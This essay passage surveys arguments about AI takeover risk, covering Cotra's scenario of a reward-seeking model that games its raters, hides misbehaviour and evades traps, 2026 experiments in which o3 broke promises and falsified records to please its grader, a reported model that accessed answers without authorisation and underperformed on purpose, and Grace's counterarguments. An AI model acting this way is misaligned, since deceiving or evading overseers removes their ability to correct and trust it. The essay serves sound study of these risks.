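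The raters will sometimes be wrong. Cotra wrote that if the medieval Catholic Church had trained Alex, it would have earned more reward by hiding any discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun. Modern raters may prefer an answer that sounds right to one that is right, or overlook harm that is spread thinly over many people. In all these cases, doing whatever earns the most reward, which Cotra called playing the training game, earns more than being honest. Even if Magma managed to remove every such case, honesty would only earn as much reward as playing the training game, so training would not favor it.

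While Magma is in control, the damage is limited. Alex flatters people and hides some awkward facts, as many human employees do. Magma then releases hundreds of thousands or even millions of copies to do research, and they speed it up so much that people can no longer follow it, just as someone from 1700 could not follow a sped-up film of the next three centuries. Magma's staff can still reward Alex for broad results such as rising profits, but they cannot judge the decisions that produced those results.

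At some point, Alex could get more reward by seizing control of the reward process than by continuing to please people. It could take over the computers that record its scores and stop anyone from changing them. Cotra thought a takeover was also likely if Alex had some other motive, since people would still control its future and could retrain it. A benevolent Alex would be an exception, but she saw no good reason to expect one, because Alex would have had to play the same training game whatever its motives.

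Soares's account was that the AI's abilities generalise but its alignment does not. Cotra argued that if Alex is seeking reward, a takeover would result from its training generalising well. Alex would still be doing what it learned to do, so better generalisation would make the problem worse.

The step from reward-seeking to a takeover is less certain than the one before it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* notes that the classic reward-seeker cares only about its score on the current task, and that several similar motives are at least as plausible and carry different risks. Christiano also agreed that training an AI to maximise a reward does not generally make it care about reward. Cotra would reply that most other motives also lead to a takeover, but that holds only if those motives are ambitious enough to make a takeover worthwhile.

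### Would punishing bad behaviour help?

Suppose Magma catches Alex trying to get around its security. Magma could give the attempt a large negative reward and search the records for similar cases, which would reduce the misbehaviour it can see. But Alex could learn either "never do this" or "never do this when someone might find out", and both lessons avoid the penalty. The second earns more reward whenever Alex can misbehave undetected. Cotra expected penalties to favour an AI that waits until a takeover would succeed, because nobody could punish it afterwards.

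In her *Appendices*, she discussed several improvements that she thought would change how Alex gamed its training but wouldn't stop it. More careful raters would make fewer mistakes for Alex to exploit, but Alex could learn what fools them. Magma could also set traps, such as a fake opportunity for Alex to change its own scores. Alex would behave better whenever it suspected a trap. But if it found a security flaw using knowledge that no human had, it could be confident that nobody had planted the flaw as a test.

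Some researchers hoped that honesty would be easier for a network to learn than deception, or that lessons from early training would last, just as children taught not to steal usually don't steal as adults. Cotra thought neither effect was likely to outweigh a steady reward for deception. She also pointed out that Alex would know a lot about the world before its first reward, so it would not be much like an impressionable child.

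Cotra was more hopeful about methods that do not treat good behaviour as proof of good motives. Researchers could learn to read a model's motives from its internal workings. They could try to trick models into thinking that a takeover was possible and select against those that attempted one, probably with another model's help in making the deception convincing. Raters could reward models for using honest methods rather than for getting impressive results. Companies could also stop at models too weak to seize control and use those models' advice on alignment, or on how to ban stronger ones. Cotra claimed that companies would have to do more than the basics to prevent a takeover, but she did not claim that preventing one would be extremely difficult.

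She would change her mind mainly if someone found a flaw in the argument. Experiments might also help if researchers could repeatedly predict how training would fail to produce the behaviour it rewards, such as a model rewarded for approaching red objects going to purple ones instead. In 2022, she thought models were too limited for most experiments to be informative.

### What have experiments found since?

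By 2026, researchers could test part of Cotra's argument directly. A model trying to do what its developers want behaves the same as one trying to please its grader whenever the grader rewards the right thing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research, trained two copies of a model on different invented articles and papers. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. A model that cares only about its developers' wishes should do what the leadership wants in both cases, while a reward-seeker should do what the grader rewards.

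They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then turned out to need the tool to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
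|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second honesty test, about falsifying records, showed the same pattern. So did 14 evaluations of coding style, where the choice has no moral weight: on average, the model sided with the grader more as training went on. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the model's preference changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the model was just becoming more responsive to authority in general.

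A model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward served as a check on the method. On one coding-style choice, it shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version of the same model. A second cheating model, whose habit of cheating was weaker, shifted far less.

These results support the middle step of Cotra's argument, that reinforcement learning can teach a model to follow its grader against its developers' wishes. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), suggests that this happens because working out what the grader wants scores well in many different environments, which is close to Cotra's own reason. But Cotra assumed that companies would at least do basic safety training, and these versions of o3 had none. The strength of the trend also varied between evaluations.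 The test does not distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that uses it to protect some other aim, and it does not show that either would attempt a takeover.

There is also some evidence for her worry about concealment. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model, which describes the model gaining unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitting a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Højmark and colleagues also found that models could recognise a question about graders as a test and choose the answer that looked aligned. They therefore changed the models' beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt.

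Evidence on how alignment training generalises is relevant to both arguments. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Schoen and colleagues in which this training carried over significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. They see this as preliminary evidence that a model may learn what graders reward in particular settings without changing its underlying preferences. In other experiments they cite, training a model to cheat openly made it behave worse in unrelated situations. Developers can partly prevent this by telling the model during training that the cheating is allowed, which suggests that how a model interprets its training affects what it learns.

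Soares would expect alignment to carry over poorly, but none of these experiments tests his central prediction, because none follows a model through a large gain in ability from its own learning. Cotra's last step is just as hard to test because, as she noted, nobody can safely test a model by giving it a real chance to overthrow humanity.

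## How did Katja Grace challenge the case for doom and the belief that AI cannot be slowed?

Yudkowsky, Soares and Cotra each gave reasons to expect a powerful AI to turn against people. Katja Grace, who worked on the research project AI Impacts, asked whether the basic argument behind such fears was complete. In a second post, in December 2022, she asked why people who believed the argument had put so little effort into slowing AI down.

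### The three-step case

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, pieced the argument together from countless conversations with people who worry about AI. By superhuman AI she meant systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human. The case has three steps:

1. Superhuman AIs will probably be goal-directed. Such systems are useful, and training may produce them even when nobody intends it.
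2. Their goals will probably be so bad that the future they want would be worth no more to people than an empty universe. Nobody knows how to specify human values, or how to give an AI any chosen goal reliably.
3. The future will therefore probably be very bad, because these AIs will take control of it, either quickly or by gradually gathering power.

Grace called her objections gaps because someone might fill them. Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, two alignment researchers, tried to fill them in a long reply. They argued that without big advances in alignment, AI development would probably end in catastrophe eventually, but they did not address how soon.

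### Would a useful AI try to control everything?

Grace pointed out that "goal-directed" can mean different things. The dangerous kind of AI is a utility maximiser, which always takes the action it expects to score best on one fixed measure of how good the world is. It has a reason to seize anything that might help, including resources that people need. But an AI can pursue a goal without being a maximiser. Grace imagined a household robot that could keep a house tidy by following a huge number of simple rules about how to move in each situation, without ever looking for a new way to tidy. She also thought that if maximisers did damage whenever their goals were slightly wrong, customers would prefer less single-minded AI, much as employers often prefer staff who follow rules.

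Jenner and Treutlein replied that the case for doom does not need utility maximisers. They assumed only that people will want AIs that reliably achieve difficult things. An AI can drive a car across town without doing anything strange. But nobody knows how to prevent all diseases, so an AI that did so would have to find new methods, and they expected most of these to include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people. Competition also makes objectives more difficult, since an election is harder to win when the other party has a powerful AI too.

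They agreed with Grace that people would mostly avoid building AIs they knew would cause disaster. Her point about incentives therefore holds if harmful behaviour shows up early, in systems that people can still correct, but not if AIs behave well until they are too strong to stop. Yudkowsky and Christiano had disagreed about which of these would happen.

### How close do an AI's values need to be?

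Grace argued that an AI's values do not have to match anyone's exactly. People's values differ, so an AI whose values fell within the human range would be no worse, on average, than leaving the future to some other person. Yudkowsky had argued that value is fragile because without one part of it, such as boredom, the best future might be the same perfect moment repeating forever. Grace answered that a face without a nose also looks badly wrong, yet AI trained on photographs almost never leaves out the nose. She thought an AI that learned values from plenty of examples might make similarly small mistakes.

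Jenner and Treutlein accepted part of this, agreeing that errors do little harm if they are small everywhere. Suppose *U* is the true value of an outcome, *V* is the AI's estimate of it, and the two never differ by more than ε. The AI picks the outcome with the highest *V*. It can overrate that outcome by at most ε and underrate the truly best one by at most ε, so its choice is at most 2ε worse than the best.

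They were more worried about an AI whose values are right in most situations and badly wrong in a few. If people reward an AI whenever their cameras show that all is well, it gets the same reward for hacking the cameras as for solving the problem. A capable AI that searches for the highest score may well find such cases. Similarly, AI can generate ordinary faces, but a search for the image that a face detector rates most highly does not produce a face. This is a good answer to Grace's analogy, and the later experiments in which o3 learned to side with its grader make it less hypothetical. Her narrower point still holds, because showing that alignment will be imperfect does not show that it will be fatal.

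Grace also argued that only long-term goals make taking over the universe worthwhile. For example, someone who cares most about winning a timed chess game should not spend the time raising money to play chess better. Jenner and Treutlein replied that if an AI could take over within a year, goals reaching a few years ahead would be enough.

### Could AI overpower a whole society?

Grace's objections hold up best against the third step. She argued that humans are powerful mainly because they share discoveries and build on them over generations. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. An AI somewhat cleverer than any one person should not be able to outdo a whole society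 either, especially if it has no money or legal rights and nobody trusts it. Grace admitted that AIs would probably be better than people at absorbing knowledge and coordinating. Her argument makes a sudden takeover by the first superhuman AI seem less likely, but it does not rule out a later one.

Jenner and Treutlein replied with a different claim, that developers will keep building stronger AIs until some can overpower humanity. A commenter objected that humanity will get stronger too. The commenter pointed out that a modern soldier is far deadlier than one with a sword, yet no single soldier can take over even a small city, and coups often fail because the plotters cannot trust one another. People might likewise use some AIs to keep others in check. One of the two researchers agreed that their reply had not dealt with this objection well, but thought AIs would probably start colluding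 at some point. Even without collusion, the researcher added, people might own the whole economy on paper and still find it harder and harder to get what they wanted.

Evidence from 2026 supports Grace about the models of that summer but suggests that her objection may not hold for long. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They described their review as relatively lightweight, and it relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Protection that comes from limited capabilities will weaken as models improve,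 perhaps without much notice. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

Grace also doubted that AI would improve itself quickly. Feedback loops can run at any speed, she wrote, and a confident prediction of doom needs evidence that this one is fast. Some evidence has since appeared. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI.

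Developers also run many AIs at once, so comparing a single AI with a whole society can be misleading. Amodei described an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm like this could take over the internet.

### Does the argument prove too much?

Grace then applied the same three steps to corporations. They pursue goals, those goals differ from humanity's, and they can do things far beyond any individual's abilities. The argument seems to imply that corporations will ruin the future, yet in practice people can mostly control the problems they cause. Someone could answer that corporations consist of humans, or are not intelligent or consistent enough. Grace replied that the argument about AI then needs to mention these things and show that AI is different.

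Jenner and Treutlein expected AI to have a clear way to become stronger than everyone else, which a corporation lacks. A corporation contains a small share of humanity, and its members only partly agree and lose a lot of effort to coordination. Another reply, *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, argues that the fair comparison is with the governments of the United States and China, which are much more powerful than any company. That comparison is less comforting, since governments have fought world wars and built nuclear arsenals. Grace's corporations argument shows that the short version of the case for doom is incomplete, but it does not refute the case. The short version leaves out a necessary premise, that AI can grow far more powerful than any human organisation.

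Grace concluded that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but she did not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments*, by someone who considered all three steps in the case for doom likely, concedes that changing one's mind about any of them would change the overall assessment. Someone who gave each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the whole case only about a 51% chance.

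### Why not slow AI down?

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) complained of a double standard. She wrote that people had spent a decade and a half trying to design a godlike, perfectly good AI, and when that proved too hard, they dismissed slowing AI down as unrealistic because it would require coordinating many people.

In point 4 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky had argued that people cannot just decide not to build AGI, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. If every leading company held back, weaker ones would eventually catch up, so restraint would only postpone the deadline unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide. Christiano was less dismissive of restraint, though COVID had left him with doubts too.

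Grace thought delaying AI by even a couple of years could be worth a great deal. Safety researchers would get more done, relations between countries might improve, and public opinion can shift fast, as it did in February 2020. She also doubted that the delay would be that short, because regulation and public distaste often hold technologies back for much longer.

Grace used "slowing down" to mean anything that reduced the general pace of AI development, moved effort from dangerous work to safer work, or stopped some kinds of work until people could be confident they were safe. Many of these measures are fairly ordinary. Researchers could refuse to build risky systems, and companies could agree in advance on when to pause. Governments could restrict the production and sale of computing hardware. Journals could record who made a discovery first but withhold the details, similar to an arrangement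 that the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues made in the 1940s to keep nuclear research from helping Germany.

Grace also argued that coordination does not always need a treaty. Almost nobody eats sand, for example, because almost nobody wants to. If a certain kind of AI would kill the people who built it, good information might be enough to deter most potential builders.

She also listed valuable technologies that societies have held back over safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills 500,000 people a year. These examples are good evidence that a profitable technology can be stopped, but weaker evidence that one can be stopped when governments expect it to decide who is militarily dominant. One critic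 of such comparisons pointed out that the great powers agreed to nuclear limits after they had built their arsenals, whereas slowing AI would require them to hold back before they have the most powerful systems.

### When does it make sense to race?

Many people worry that if careful developers slow down, reckless ones will win. Grace examined this with a simple game in which two players each choose whether to build a powerful AI, at a cost of 1 unit. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of doom, in which both players lose 10. If the world survives, a lone builder takes 10 from the other player, while two builders take nothing from each other. The average results are:

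| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | You 0, rival 0 | You −10, rival −1 |
| You build | You −1, rival −10 | You −6, rival −6 |

A player who builds alone loses 1 and is then equally likely to gain or lose 10, for an average of −1. If both build, each loses 1 and has a 50% chance of losing another 10, for an average of −6. Each player does best by copying the other, so if both hold back, neither has a reason to change, and both are better off than if they race.

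The result depends on the chance of doom, *p*. A lone builder gets −1 − 10*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 9 − 20*p*, which is better than the 0 from not building only if *p* is below 45%. If a rival builds, building gives −1 − 10*p* and holding back gives −10, so building is better until *p* reaches 90%. The situation is an ordinary arms race if *p* is below 45%, and nobody should build if it is above 90%.

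Grace stressed that her numbers were made up and that the loss from extinction would not really be ten times the cost of the research. If the loss were 100 units, building alone would stop being worthwhile at a *p* of about 8%. But the 90% threshold would stay the same, because a player who holds back still dies if the rival's AI kills everyone. So even people who think AI is very dangerous may have a reason to race if they are sure that someone else will. They need some way to check that their rivals are holding back.

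In a more detailed model, Grace let players divide their effort between safety and speed, with half of each player's safety work also helping the other. In one example, unaligned AGI had only a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival put everything into speed. The other player's best choice was still to put everything into safety, because making the rival's AI safer was worth more than a chance of winning. Other plausible settings favour racing, so the model mainly shows that intuition is a poor guide. *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (Grace, 2023) adds that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself.

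### Would a pause store up a bigger jump?

Critics also argue that a pause could make AI more dangerous. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so whoever resumed first might make one large leap, with few intermediate systems to learn from. Critics add that safety research works better on advanced AI, so if only a limited delay is possible, it should come later. Grace found both arguments plausible but knew of no decisive analysis. The first applies most strongly to a pause only on training new models. Limits on computing hardware, which she also suggested, would reduce the buildup of unused computing power.

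Amodei made the second argument in September 2026. He thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that studying their dangers was like doing psychology experiments on bacteria. By 2026 he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, which is about as long a delay as Grace had thought worth fighting for. His reasoning works for alignment research, but she also wanted time for politics and public opinion to change, and extra time for that would have been useful in 2023 too.

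### Who wants to slow down now?

A reviewer on LessWrong later judged that Grace's December post had probably been very influential, and recalled that slowing AI became a much more common goal around that time. MIRI turned towards policy and public communication in January 2024. MIRI's *The Problem* describes human extinction as the default outcome unless governments halt development. Yudkowsky and Soares called for a halt in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This was only a partial reversal, because point 4 of "AGI Ruin" had already made an exception for a complete worldwide stop.

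Companies have been less consistent. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, but by September Amodei was calling for slower progress. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that their governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that the call for a global slowdown was gaining support among the heads of the largest AI companies. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX had responded favourably. Karpf questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and noted that Anthropic wanted to slow the race while it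 was winning.

Anthropic's own leaked draft bill also drew criticism. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes it can be built safely.

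Soares was not persuaded. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026), his username, said he did not know whether it was right to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that competitors would do it less safely. But he was confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater responsibility to change the circumstances. Grace's game gives a self-interested reason to agree, since a player who builds only because the rival is building would still be better off if both stopped.
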